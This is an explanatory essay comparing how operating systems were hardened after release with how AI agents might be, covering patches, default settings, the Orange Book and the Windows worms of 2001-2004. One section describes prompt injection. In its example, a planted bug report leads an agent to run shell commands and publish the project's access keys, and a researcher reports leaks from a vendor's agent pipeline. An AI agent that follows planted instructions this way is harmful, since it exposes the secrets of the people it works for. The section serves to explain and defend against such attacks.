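# Whether AI products are hardened after release: patches, default settings, and the precedent of operating systems

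## What patching, hardening and secure defaults mean

Hardening a piece of software means reducing what an attacker can reach or do in it. Vendors can do this before release, but they have mostly done it afterwards, repairing flaws as people find them and gradually tightening the settings. *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* (2023), a guide by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the NSA, the FBI and agencies from six other countries, calls this a "vicious cycle of creating and applying fixes" and objects that customers have had to install the repairs at their own expense.

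Makers of desktop operating systems have been through that cycle since the 1990s, and makers of phones, connected devices and cloud services followed them. Since 2025 the same question has come up for AI agents, which are language models connected to tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a browser or an email account. Agents have ordinary software flaws that can be patched, but they also have a weakness called prompt injection, which has no complete patch because a language model takes in its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. How far the precedent applies to agents depends partly on what counts as hardening, and the vocabulary for that comes from conventional computer security.

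### Vulnerabilities and how they become public

A vulnerability is a flaw in a product that lets an attacker do something the product's security rules should prevent, such as reading another user's mail or running a program on a stranger's computer. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program is a voluntary international effort that catalogues publicly disclosed vulnerabilities and gives each a number, such as CVE-2009-3953. The vendor normally also publishes an advisory, which is a public notice that lists the affected versions and the recommended remedy.

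In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds a flaw reports it privately to the vendor and keeps it secret until an agreed date, when both publish it. This period of secrecy, called the embargo, gives the vendor time to prepare a patch before the flaw is public, when attackers are more likely to build tools to exploit it, as Souppaya and Scarfone point out in *Guide to Enterprise Patch Management Planning* (2022), their handbook for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

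Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), in force since 25 August 2026, organisations that assign CVE numbers should treat an insecure default setting as a vulnerability, though they may exempt defaults that are well documented and widely known. They are not allowed to base a decision solely on the product being AI. Two other provisions make the CVE catalogue an uncertain guide to flaws in AI products. First, the rules recommend publication when a flaw could do significant harm or when somebody besides the vendor has to act, so a vendor that fixes a lesser flaw on its own servers may never create a record. Second, a way around an "inherently imperfect" detection technique does not ordinarily count as a vulnerability. A filter that tries to recognise prompt injections seems to be such a technique, and if so, many successful attacks will not appear in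 the catalogue. CISA and its partners also warn that a long list of CVEs is not necessarily a bad sign, since vendors that test their products well find more vulnerabilities.

Advisories often carry a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). In its current versions, scores of 7.0 to 8.9 are high and scores of 9.0 or more are critical. According to *Vulnerability Metrics*, the scoring page of the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), CVSS "is not a measure of risk". NVD staff score the innate features of a flaw and leave out whether anyone is exploiting it. When a vendor announces a flaw without giving details, the staff's stated practice (as of 2024) is to assume the worst and enter a 10.0, so a top score can reflect a lack of public information about the flaw.

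### Patches and damage limits

A patch is a change to released software that removes or blocks a vulnerability. An administrator can also switch off the vulnerable feature, put the machine behind a firewall or uninstall the program, but Souppaya and Scarfone note that only a patch or a newer version can eliminate the flaw completely and keep the functionality. The vendor may need days, weeks or months to produce a patch, or may have stopped supporting the product. An organisation that has the patch may still wait for a scheduled outage, test the patch first, or install other patches before it.

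Switching off a feature and isolating a machine both shrink the attack surface, the set of channels through which an attacker can reach a system. Least privilege and sandboxes limit the damage if an attacker gets in anyway. Least privilege means giving each user and program only the rights the job requires, so that an attacker can do less with a stolen account. A sandbox enforces limits on which files, network addresses and programs a piece of code can reach. An attacker who takes over code inside a sandbox is confined to it unless the sandbox also has a flaw.

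### Secure by default and secure by design

Suppose an operating system includes a service that lets other computers on the network fetch files. Its programmers wrote it in C, a language that allows a program to write past the end of the memory it has reserved. An attacker sends a file name too long for that memory, the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, and the attacker takes control of the machine.

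One way to deal with this is to ship the service switched off. The product is then secure by default, at least in this respect, because the user must act to weaken it. Most people never share files, so most machines never listen for the attacker's message. The flaw is still in the code, though, and anyone who turns the service on is fully exposed to it.

The vendor could instead leave the service on and rewrite it in a memory-safe language such as Rust or Go, which blocks writes outside the reserved memory. This would make the service secure by design against this class of bug. It would protect everyone, including people who share files, and would also stop future variations on the long file name. A rewrite would not prevent logic errors, such as forgetting to check the password before sending a file.

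CISA and its partners recommend both approaches and acknowledge that products built securely by design will still have vulnerabilities. They argue that redesign is justified because a small number of root causes produces a large share of vulnerabilities. Many vendors publish a hardening guide, which lists settings the customer should tighten. Many customers never hear of these guides, and attackers can use them to find weak spots. The agencies want vendors to make the tight settings the default and instead publish a "loosening guide" that explains the risk of relaxing each setting.

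### Agents, harnesses and prompt injection

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding a harness, the ordinary software around the model that turns its output into actions and enforces permissions. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, credits V. Trivedy of the software company LangChain with popularizing the formula "agent = model + harness" in early 2026. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) explains that when the model's text contains a structured request to use a tool, the harness executes the request and appends the result to the model's input, and the model then continues. An agent may repeat this loop many times, whereas a chatbot can answer in one pass.

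The harness usually holds the permission rules, and it may run the agent's commands in a sandbox. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the boundary that the system can enforce, from the permissions, which determine what the agent may do inside that boundary without asking. They fail independently, so if a user approves a harmful command by mistake, a working sandbox still contains it.

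Prompt injection is an attack that plants text in material an agent reads so that the agent follows the attacker's instructions. Suppose a software project uses an agent to handle incoming bug reports. A stranger submits a report with a few shell commands that supposedly reproduce the bug. The agent runs them, and one prints the project's access keys. The agent then includes the output in its public reply, so the stranger gets the keys without breaking into the project's computers.

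In Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, Elad Meged of Novee Security said he had tried an attack of this kind on three AI vendors' own code repositories, under the vendors' default settings, and that Anthropic's pipeline leaked secrets. He said the planted text only delivered the attack, and the fault lay in the harness, which approved a command because it looked safe and then published the output by default. If he is right, a vendor can prevent a good deal of harm without making the model better at resisting planted text. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and concluded that a model's safety training does not reliably carry over once developers give it tools, memory and autonomy, which is some reason not to rely on the model alone.

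### Where an AI product can change after release

A vendor can change an AI product in three places: the model, the harness and the vendor's own servers. Whether users have to do anything depends mostly on where the changed part runs.

| Place of change | Typical change | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Further training to resist planted instructions | Nothing if the vendor hosts the model, unless the customer has fixed on an older version; download the new model if it runs on the user's machine |
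| Harness | A repaired permission check, a sandbox, a new default | Nothing if the vendor hosts the harness; otherwise install the update, or leave automatic updating on |
| Vendor's servers | Filters on incoming and outgoing text, account limits, remote switches for features | Nothing |

A harness on the user's own computer has the same problems with late updates as any desktop program. A new default may also affect only new installations, while existing users keep their old settings. Some harness changes give the user more to do. For example, a permission prompt protects only people who read it, and people who see many prompts tend to approve them unread, which is known as approval fatigue. Changes on the vendor's servers reach everyone at once, but the vendor can reverse them just as fast, and outsiders may not notice the change or its reversal.

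### Four tests of hardening

Hardening is a matter of degree, and a product can improve in one respect but not in another. Four tests distinguish the most important respects.

1. The vendor fixes flaws quickly. The relevant measure is the time from a report, or from the first attack, to a patch.
2. Fixes reach installations. A patch that users have not installed protects nobody, so this test looks at how many copies run the repaired version after a week, a month or a year.
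3. Defaults tighten. The evidence is what a new user gets without changing anything, compared across releases.
4. The vendor removes recurring causes. A point fix closes one reported route; a structural fix removes the cause that many routes share.

The fourth is the hardest to judge from outside, because a series of quick fixes for individual flaws can look like progress. Meged described such a series to Help Net Security. He said Anthropic patched each flaw he found and paid him for his findings, but he claims each patch showed him where to look next. If so, Anthropic fixed the flaws quickly without addressing their causes. This is one researcher's account, and he adds that some vendors have since made meaningful improvements.

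### What each kind of fix saves: a worked example

An installation's exposure window is the time from when a flaw can be exploited until that installation has the patch. Adding up the windows of all installations gives a total in installation-days, which makes the tests comparable.

Suppose a product has 100,000 installations and a vulnerable feature that is on by default. The vendor releases a patch 10 days after attackers learn of the flaw. From then on, half of the remaining unpatched installations update every 14 days, so 50,000 are still vulnerable two weeks after the patch and 25,000 after four weeks.

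Before the patch, the exposure is 100,000 × 10 = 1.0 million installation-days. After it, the number still vulnerable on day t is 100,000 × 2^(−t/14), and summing that over all later days gives 100,000 × 14 / ln 2, or about 2.0 million (ln 2 is about 0.693). The average installation thus waits 20 days for its update, longer than the half-life of 14, because the slow updaters pull the average up. In general, with N installations, a share s of them with the feature on, a vendor delay of d days and an uptake half-life of h days:

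exposure = s × N × (d + h / ln 2)

| Case | Before the patch (millions) | After the patch (millions) | Total (millions) | Saved (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 1.00 | 2.02 | 3.02 | – |
| Vendor takes 5 days instead of 10 | 0.50 | 2.02 | 2.52 | 0.50 |
| Half-life of 7 days instead of 14 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 2.01 | 1.01 |
| Vendor fixes the flaw on its own servers | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.02 |
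| Feature ships off, 5% of users enable it | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 2.87 |

Halving the time users take to install a patch prevents twice as much exposure as halving the time the vendor takes to release it. Shipping the feature turned off prevents 95% of the exposure, even for flaws that nobody has found yet. A structural fix reduces the number of flaws. Ten such flaws a year would cause about 30 million installation-days of exposure, and a redesign that prevents half of them would avoid 15 million.

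The half-life of 14 days is a plausible assumption. The security company Qualys measured how long vulnerabilities survived in its customers' scans. Its *Internet Explorer Half-life 2013* (2014) gives an average half-life of 30 days for 2009 and 17 days for Internet Explorer in 2013, against a goal of less than 7. With a half-life of 30 days, the exposure after the patch would be 4.3 million. The split between vendor delay and deployment delay comes from the research literature. In *The Attack of the Clones*, Nappa, Johnson and colleagues followed 1,593 vulnerabilities in ten Windows applications across 8.4 million computers. They found that when attack code appeared, the median share of vulnerable machines with the patch was at most 14%. Applications with automatic updating had a significantly shorter median time to patch.

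The 5% is an assumption, not a measured figure. It is plausible for a feature that few people need, like file sharing on a home computer. The share could be far higher for a feature that is the reason people bought the product, such as an agent's ability to run commands. If 60% of users switch it on, the saving falls to 40%. The calculation also assumes that users who switch the feature on update as fast as everyone else.

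Exposure also differs from harm, because the sum treats every installation as equally reachable and every day as equally dangerous, and attackers don't treat them that way. The sum also assumes that each remaining installation is as likely to update in month six as in week one. Cyentia's *Patching, Fast and Slow*, an account of a research consultancy's remediation data, instead describes a long tail of late repairs. This tail can add more exposure than all the other installations combined. If 10,000 of the 100,000 installations never update, they alone add 3.65 million installation-days in the first year after the patch, more than the total in the original example. A patched computer can also become vulnerable again when another program installs an old copy of the same code, as Nappa and colleagues observed.

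Finally, the example assumes that the patch works. If it blocks only one route and an attacker finds another a month later, the count starts again from 100,000.

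## Why operating systems shipped with open defaults, 1988 to 2001

Until about 2001, most operating systems shipped with network services running and weak barriers between one user or program and the rest of the machine. Researchers had already seen the risks of open systems on a shared network in 1988, before most people had heard of the internet.

### The Morris worm and the founding of CERT

On the evening of 2 November 1988, a program written by the graduate student Robert Tappan Morris began copying itself across the internet, which then linked about 60,000 computers, many of them at universities and research laboratories. The Morris worm, as it is now called, destroyed no files, but it copied itself so often that infected machines became extremely slow.

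GAO's *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, describes four ways the worm got into computers. The mail program sendmail had a debugging feature that let a remote operator send it programs to run. A utility called fingerd, which gave out users' names and telephone extensions, had a software flaw. The worm also guessed passwords, and it exploited a Unix feature that let users list "trusted" computers whose users could log in without a password. Unlike the fingerd flaw, the debugging feature and the trust lists worked as intended, and were included because they made the machines easier to run.

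Press accounts said the worm infected 6,000 computers. Somebody apparently got this number by applying MIT's estimated infection rate of 10% to the whole internet. A Harvard researcher who asked users put the total between 1,000 and 3,000.

Programmers at Berkeley, whose Unix was the basis for many commercial versions, posted patches for both programs within two days. Several vendors reportedly still had none after a month. Officials at one major vendor told GAO that a single fix required about 12 patches, because the company sold several kinds of machine with several versions of Unix on each. They also said that sending a patch to thousands of users could cost millions of dollars. Later that winter, intruders exploited another flaw, in a file-transfer program, which Berkeley had patched in October. They got into a computer at Mitre, a research contractor, where managers had patched many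 machines but missed that one. They also got into machines at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory whose vendor had not released a patch.

In mid-November 1988 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set up the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT, later the CERT Coordination Center) at Carnegie Mellon University. With a core staff of five and more than 100 specialists on call, CERT coordinated responses to emergencies and passed on information about vulnerabilities and fixes. This made it easier to repair systems after release, but CERT could only make recommendations, and vendors remained free to ship whatever they liked.

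### What Windows users received

Windows 95 and 98 put no permissions on files, so anyone who sat down at the computer, and any program that person ran, could read or change everything on the disk. *Why Information Security is Hard*, a 2001 paper by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, cites them as examples of platforms with "little or no security support".

Windows NT, Microsoft's system for businesses, had accounts and file permissions. Anderson says they were often irrelevant in practice, because most applications ran with administrator rights or needed the user to enable dangerously powerful services. Its successor, Windows 2000, came out in February 2000, and the server editions installed Microsoft's web server by default. A company that bought a server edition to store files therefore also had a web server to patch, perhaps without knowing it.

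Windows XP brought NT's account system to home users in October 2001, but its default user accounts had administrator rights, so a malicious program could still change anything. XP also included a simple firewall to block unsolicited connections from the network. Microsoft left it off by default until 2004 for fear of breaking older programs, and put the settings in network menus that many users never opened.

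### OpenBSD's closed defaults and what they cost

OpenBSD, a free Unix-like system that volunteers have been building since the mid-1990s, ships with all non-essential services disabled. Its developers reason that a novice who has to find out how to turn a service on is more likely to learn about the risks. They have also been auditing the code since the summer of 1996, with a team of six to twelve people who check every critical component file by file. The auditors fix any bug they find without waiting for proof that an attacker could use it. By their own account they fixed thousands of security issues in the first year and found far fewer afterwards.

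OpenBSD advertised the result in an old presentation slide, *Secure By Default*, with the line "Four years without a remote hole in the default install!" A remote hole is a flaw that attackers can exploit over the network. OpenBSD's current home page lists two "in a heck of a long time". kornak (2006), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, wondered in *OpenBSD 3.9 released* how other systems would compare. Another reader called the number meaningless because anyone could match it by shipping Debian, a popular version of Linux, with every service removed.

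That is partly right. The number reflects both how little the default installation exposes and how good the code is, and it is of little use to someone who then adds a web server. But a user who keeps the defaults is safer.

Operating systems shipped with open defaults partly because many customers wanted the convenience and features these provided. George Shaffer, an administrator who wrote GeodSoft's *Hardening Concepts*, placed Windows at the open end of the range of defaults and OpenBSD at the closed end. He thought OpenBSD's developers had put code quality ahead of rapid feature growth, and that newcomers would find the system somewhat harder to use. When some authors recommended turning off file sharing on Windows web servers, Shaffer objected that this would remove one of the main reasons to use Windows. He recommended blocking file-sharing traffic from the internet with a firewall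 instead.

Any loss of market share is harder to measure, because people can copy OpenBSD freely and there are no sales figures to show how many use it. It has remained a volunteer project supported by contributions, while Windows came to run on the great majority of desktop computers. Secure defaults can't explain all of that gap, since Windows also had far more applications and came preinstalled on new PCs. But Shaffer noted that nearly every open-source operating system used OpenSSH, the OpenBSD project's program for encrypted remote logins. It replaced telnet, which was insecure, and administrators could adopt it without giving up their existing systems.

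### The Orange Book and the C2 rating

The US government tried to use its purchasing power to improve computer security. In 1985 the Defense Department issued the final version of its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, which sorted systems into classes by security. The most important class for commercial products was C2, which required a system to identify each user, let users decide who could open their files, prevent one user from recovering another's deleted data, and log who did what.

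*Assessing Controlled Access Protection*, Baker's guide for Defense Department analysts, reprints the policy behind the demand for C2. The policy, issued in July 1987, gave federal agencies five years to bring this level of protection to every computer that held classified or sensitive data that some of its users were not entitled to see. The Defense Department set its own deadline of 1992. These rules covered the systems that agencies ran, not the products they bought, but buying a rated product was a convenient way to comply, so vendors had a reason to want the rating.

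Agencies did not always wait for a C2 security rating before buying an operating system. The National Security Agency (NSA) gave Windows NT 3.5 that rating on 31 July 1995. According to Route Fifty's *C2 rating aside, NT isn't secure* (1995), the Defense Department had by then bought close to 100,000 copies of NT over three years. *C2 Certification* (Lent, 1995) reported a survey that found NT at 23% of federal sites, and said NT had been gaining ground without the rating.

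The rating was also a poor guide to NT's security in ordinary use. At a conference in the spring of 1995, the consultant Robert Wainright started an NT machine from a floppy disk and then read, copied and deleted protected files. NT kept no record of this because it was never running. The NSA said that no system could get a C2 rating if its hardware allowed this. Microsoft's head of certification explained that the two Compaq computers in the evaluation had their floppy drives disabled. Several of the critics in the article had something to gain because they worked with companies that sold add-on cards to lock the drive, but Microsoft conceded that a smart user could get around NT's protections this way.

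The rating may even have discouraged closer scrutiny. The Defense Information Systems Agency was about to install NT across a network of 6,500 nodes and had hired a contractor to review it. The contractor concluded that NT could not meet the C2 requirements because of the floppy problem. The agency's chief information officer said she hadn't known of this conclusion and that she looked to the NSA, which had "just certified" the product.

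Novell, which sold a competing network system, pointed out that the NSA had evaluated NT only on machines "not connected to anything". Microsoft's *Windows NT C2 Evaluations* (1999) records that on 2 December 1999 NT 4.0 received a C2 rating that covered networked use. NT 4.0 had been on sale since 1996, and Windows 2000 replaced it eleven weeks after the rating. According to Microsoft's *Windows NT 4.0 and C2*, the evaluators examined NT 4.0 with Service Pack 6a and one further patch, on four models of Compaq server, in six configurations. Microsoft acknowledged that not all customers would use the C2 configuration. Malisow (2000), in *DoD-Certified Trusted Systems And You*, told administrators that the military could now use NT 4.0 "off the shelf", but Microsoft's *Deploying Windows NT 4.0 in a C2 Evaluated Configuration* says that administrators had to complete a list of tasks to reach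 the rated state.

According to Baker, evaluators tested the security functions of products in every class but tried to break in only from class B2 upwards, so C2 products were rated without any attempt to break into them. A rating also applied only to a particular version. If the vendor patched the product, it had to take the new version through a separate process to keep the rating, which conflicted with a policy of fixing flaws quickly. Lipner (2015), in *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, calls the evaluations "time-consuming and costly for commercial vendors". Vendors added accounts, permissions and logs because of the evaluations, but the defaults did not change.

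### Anderson's economic explanation

Anderson argued that insecurity comes at least as much from bad incentives as from missing technology. His case, with one addition about licences, rests on three premises.

An operating system becomes more valuable as more people use it, because developers write programs for the system with the most users. The first copy may cost millions to produce, and later copies almost nothing. Customers who have bought programs and learned the system find it expensive to leave. Such markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, so a vendor gains by arriving first and can rationally decide to "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". The same incentive explains the open defaults, because strict permissions make developers' work harder, and until one firm dominates, the vendor needs developers more than it needs any other group.

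**Buyers cannot judge how secure software is.** Anderson uses an example from the economist George Akerlof. Suppose 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each are for sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, so only bad cars are left, and the price falls to $1,000 once buyers notice. A software vendor that spends an extra year on security is like the owner of a good car, because customers can't tell its product from a rival's and won't pay more for it.

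The Orange Book was one way to supply the missing information. Anderson credits it for having the government, which relied on the ratings, carry out the evaluations. Under the later European scheme and its successor, the Common Criteria, vendors paid for the evaluations, which gave them a reason to shop around for the most lenient evaluator.

**Most of the losses fell on people other than the vendor.** Anderson's best evidence that this weakens security comes from banking. When American customers disputed a cash-machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove them wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden was on the customer, who could almost never prove the bank wrong. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, while American banks spent less on security and had much less fraud. Software licences had a similar effect, though Anderson's paper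 doesn't discuss them. Consumer licences of the time typically disclaimed liability for damage and offered at most a refund or a replacement disc. Some losses fell on people who had never bought the product. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's observation that a user might spend $100 to protect his own computer but not even $1 to stop attackers from using it against Amazon.

### When shipping early pays

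These premises can be put as an inequality. Let G be the vendor's gain from shipping now instead of waiting until the product is more secure. Let L be the total extra loss that everyone can expect from the flaws and open settings, and v the fraction of it that the vendor bears. The vendor ships early when

G > v × L

As an invented example, suppose the vendor gains 10 by shipping, the total expected loss is 30, and the vendor's part of that loss is 4 (so v is 4/30, or about 13%). The vendor ships and comes out 6 ahead, while customers and strangers lose 26. If the vendor had to bear the whole loss, it would wait. Waiting becomes the better choice for the vendor only when its part of the loss is larger than its gain.

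| Case | Gain | Total loss | Vendor's part | Vendor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described | 10 | 30 | 4 | Ships early |
| Attacks triple the losses | 10 | 90 | 12 | Waits |
| Vendor must bear half the losses | 10 | 30 | 15 | Waits |
| Vendor has already won the market | 3 | 30 | 4 | Waits |

On this account, a vendor should be open while it is competing for a market and stricter once it has won, particularly if attacks have grown. The inequality leaves out what users gain from having the product sooner, so shipping early is not always bad for them. It also counts the first vendor's gain as new value, although much of it may come from rivals.

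"Version 3" may not be secure either. Anderson imagines a product with a million bugs, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of testing to find. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year will find about one. A defender who tests for 10 million hours will find about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which doesn't follow from his inputs, but the argument works with either pair of numbers.) Repairing flaws one at a time is therefore a poor defence for a large product. Anderson thinks the defender can do better if many bugs share a cause and can be fixed together, as when a new compiler, the tool that turns source code into a running program, removes a whole class of memory errors.

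The best objection to the argument is that a vendor hoping to sell upgrades to its existing customers will suffer if they stop trusting it, whatever the licence says. If a serious attack would cost the vendor future sales worth 7 in expectation, its share of the loss rises from 4 to 11 and it should wait. Vendor officials who explained their slow patches to GAO said they screened each patch carefully because their reputation depended on the quality of their software.

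But reputation works only if customers can tell that the product was at fault and are able to switch to another. Akerlof's problem makes the first condition harder to meet, and switching costs make the second harder. A company whose programs all ran on Windows could not move to OpenBSD after one bad year. The objection from reputation is stronger when attacks are large and public, because a customer whose network has just gone down doesn't need a rating to judge the product. This pressure reaches the vendor after release, when the open defaults are already on customers' machines.

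## The worms and the hardening of Windows, 2001 to 2004

Between July 2001 and May 2004, five worms spread through computers running Windows, each exploiting a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. During the same period, Microsoft interrupted work on Windows for a security review, stopped installing its web server by default, and turned on the firewall it had left off in Windows XP. Customers, competitors, a regulator and a class-action lawyer were all pressing the company by then, so it is unclear which of them, if any, prompted these changes.

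### Five worms and their patches

| Worm | Software attacked | Patch | Outbreak | Days between | Measured infections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | Web server | 18 June 2001 | 19 July 2001 | 31 | 359,000 addresses in under 14 hours |
| Nimda | Web server, among other routes | 17 October 2000 | 18 September 2001 | 336 | 63,000 addresses seen attacking one laboratory |
| Slammer | SQL Server database | 24 July 2002 | 25 January 2003 | 185 | At least 75,000 machines |
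| Blaster | Windows 2000 and XP | 16 July 2003 | 11 August 2003 | 26 | More than 100,000 machines in a week |
| Sasser | Windows 2000 and XP | 13 April 2004 | 30 April 2004 | 17 | None comparable; press estimates ran from hundreds of thousands to over a million |

Code Red exploited a memory overflow in a search extension that came with Microsoft's web server. Microsoft (2001) warned in its bulletin of 18 June that a server was vulnerable even if nobody used the search feature. Default installations of Windows 2000 Server were exposed because they included the web server. Administrators who had followed Microsoft's security checklist and disconnected the extension were safe until they added or removed another Windows component, which reconnected it.

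In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked the worm by watching a large block of unused internet addresses, to which nobody had a legitimate reason to connect. The number of infected machines rose sharply at about eight in the morning, local time, and fell as people went home. Companies don't usually switch off their public web servers at night, so the researchers suspected that many of the infected machines were office computers whose users didn't know they were running a web server. The networks with the most infected machines belonged to Microsoft.

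From 24 July the researchers also probed 10,000 of the infected machines each day to see whether the owners had installed the patch. The patched share grew by about 1.5% a day in the last week of July, despite heavy news coverage of the worm's expected return on 1 August. The share rose from 32% to 64% only after the worm returned. On 14 August the patched share was 66% in Britain, 20% in South Korea and 13% in China.

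Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, estimated the repairs from the speed of the worm instead. In their model, a is the share of vulnerable machines already infected, and K is the number of others that one infected machine can find and infect per hour at the start:

da/dt = K × a × (1 − a)

The worm picks addresses at random, so K is proportional to the number of vulnerable machines it can reach. The fitted K was about 1.8 for 19 July and about 0.7 for 1 August, which implies that the worm could reach slightly under 40% as many vulnerable machines in the second outbreak. That suggests a larger drop than the survey, which found that about two-thirds of machines still lacked the patch. Both results could be right if some owners unplugged their servers and some internet providers blocked web traffic to their customers, as Moore and colleagues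 say some providers did. Those machines would be exposed again once the owner reconnected them or the provider lifted the block.

Nimda spread in at least five ways. It probed web servers for an older flaw, emailed itself to people, copied itself into shared folders, planted code in web pages to infect visitors, and used back doors that earlier worms had left behind. Microsoft had published a bulletin on the web-server flaw eleven months before the outbreak, and an even earlier patch, released in August 2000 for a different flaw, already blocked that attack. But an administrator who had installed the patch could still receive Nimda by email or through a shared folder. Two months after the outbreak, *A Snapshot of Global Internet Worm Activity* (Song, 2001) reported roughly 5 billion Nimda infection attempts a day.

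Slammer showed that a worm could spread too fast for administrators to patch their machines during an outbreak. The whole worm fitted into one 404-byte packet, and it could send copies without waiting for replies. Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* (2003) that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Many network operators blocked its traffic within an hour, which relieved the congestion but came too late to stop the infections. The worm carried no destructive code, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, airline flights and the data terminals of an emergency call centre.

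The patch for Slammer had been out for six months when the worm spread, but administrators had to install it by replacing files by hand. Other companies had also built a small version of the database into their own programs, so some owners didn't know they had it and, as with Code Red, could not be expected to patch it.

Blaster reached many more home users. It attacked the remote procedure call service, which lets a program on one computer run functions on another. Much of Windows depends on this service, so users could not realistically turn it off. Working attack code was public ten days after the patch, and the worm followed 16 days after that. In eWeek's *Blaster Worm on the Move*, Marty Lindner of CERT said that many home users could not get enough bandwidth to download the patch. A survey of 19 research universities put the average cost of recovery at $299,579 per university over five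 weeks.

The infection counts in the table are probably far too low. One monitor recorded at most 106,000 addresses spreading Blaster in a day, but Microsoft said its removal tool had cleaned 8 million computers in January 2004 alone. Monitors of unused addresses miss machines behind firewalls and on networks that filter the worm's traffic. Counts over long periods can also be too high, because one computer may receive a new address each time it connects.

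Sasser attacked another service that Windows ran by default, the one that checks passwords and enforces local security rules. It needed no action by the user, and the exposed machines had again not been patched. Blaster and Sasser appeared soon enough after the relevant patches to catch organisations that were still testing them. Testing is a weak excuse for Nimda and Slammer, because those patches had been available for longer. In September 2003, GAO's *Information Security* (2003) reported that patches were often available and well publicized but that organisations frequently failed to apply them quickly or correctly.

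### The memo and the halt in development

Microsoft first responded to the worms of 2001 by helping customers lock down software it had shipped with open default settings. In August it released a free tool that switched off unneeded parts of its web server. On 3 October, two weeks after Nimda, it announced a programme of free support and security tools, and said the next version of the server would be locked down by default.

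Windows XP went on sale three weeks later. On 20 December Microsoft patched a flaw in XP's Universal Plug and Play, a service for finding devices on a network. The service was on by default, and the flaw let an attacker take over the computer remotely. This was embarrassing because Microsoft had advertised XP as its most secure version of Windows.

Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman and chief software architect, sent his memo on "Trustworthy Computing" to all employees on 15 January 2002. He told them to fix security problems rather than add features when they had to choose between the two. He wrote that products should be secure "right out of the box", and that customers should be able to rely on them as they relied on electricity and the telephone. He also warned that if Microsoft failed at this, people would be unwilling or unable to use the rest of its work, which then included a large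 bet on online services.

Managers then stopped most new work on Windows at the beginning of February. About 8,500 people took part in the security review. They attended training in common security errors, and each team then wrote a threat model, a description of how an attacker might reach its component and what they could do there. Programmers searched the code for dangerous patterns, testers tried to break the component, and teams considered which features they could leave turned off by default. Microsoft had planned for the review to take a month, but it took about two, and the company put its cost at roughly $100 million.

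The reviewers looked for kinds of errors rather than only fixing individual flaws, and they asked whether a feature had to be exposed at all. But this was a single effort on a huge body of old code, and the reviewers missed the flaw that Blaster later exploited. Microsoft afterwards made such reviews a regular part of its work under the name Security Development Lifecycle.

### Services switched off in Windows Server 2003

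Windows Server 2003 came out on 24 April 2003, about a year after the review. Microsoft left the web server out of the default installation of every edition except the one it sold for running websites. An administrator who added the web server got one that delivered only static pages, and had to turn on anything else. The search extension that Code Red exploited would therefore have run only if an administrator had installed the web server and then turned the extension on. The code that handled visitors' requests also ran in a restricted account, whereas on the machines Code Red infected, the attacker had gained full control.

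Microsoft said it had turned off or reduced the rights of more than 20 services that Windows 2000 had run. It also compiled the system with a check against memory overflows. A program compiled this way places a random value next to a function's return address, and an overflow that reaches the address usually changes the value first. Before the function returns, the program compares the value with the original and stops if they differ. An attacker may still be able to crash the program but can't take it over in this way.

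Blaster tested these changes within four months. Server 2003 had the same flaw as older versions of Windows, and its remote procedure call service was on by default. According to Microsoft's engineers, the overflow check stopped the worm from infecting Server 2003. Microsoft could not switch the service off, because Windows needed it, so the remaining default to change was whether strangers on the internet could reach it.

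### Windows XP Service Pack 2

Microsoft's chief executive, Steve Ballmer, presented the plan for Service Pack 2, a free update to Windows XP, on 9 October 2003, along with a monthly schedule for patches. The update reached manufacturers on 6 August 2004. To finish it, Microsoft took engineers off the next version of Windows, which was already running late.

The service pack turned the firewall on for every network connection, including during startup. The firewall blocked unsolicited incoming connections, and when a program tried to accept them, Windows prompted the user to allow or block it. These settings would normally have protected a computer from Blaster and Sasser attacks over the internet, even without the patches. The firewall did not stop a program the user had run by mistake from sending data out, and an infected laptop could still attack other machines through any firewall exception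 the office had made for file sharing. Microsoft also changed the remote procedure call service to reject anonymous calls from other machines in most cases, which helped protect the service from attacks that got past the firewall.

To protect memory, Microsoft recompiled much of Windows for the service pack with the overflow check it had used in Server 2003. It also added support for processors that can mark areas of memory as data, which stops any code an attacker writes there from running. Few home computers had such a processor in 2004, and by default Microsoft applied this second protection only to Windows components and programs that opted in, because some older programs legitimately generated code in memory and would have crashed.

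After the update, Microsoft used a full-screen page to urge users to turn on automatic updating, but let them refuse. A new Security Center displayed warnings if automatic updating, the firewall or antivirus software was off.

These defaults broke some programs, as Microsoft had feared when it left the first firewall off. It published a list of about 50 programs that could stop working properly, including some of its own. Most were programs that waited for incoming connections, such as multiplayer games, remote administration tools and backup software, and many worked again once the user opened the firewall for them. Businesses had more to check, and some large ones told employees to wait. Microsoft let companies block automatic delivery of the service pack for 240 days, which kept their programs running but left their computers with the old defaults.

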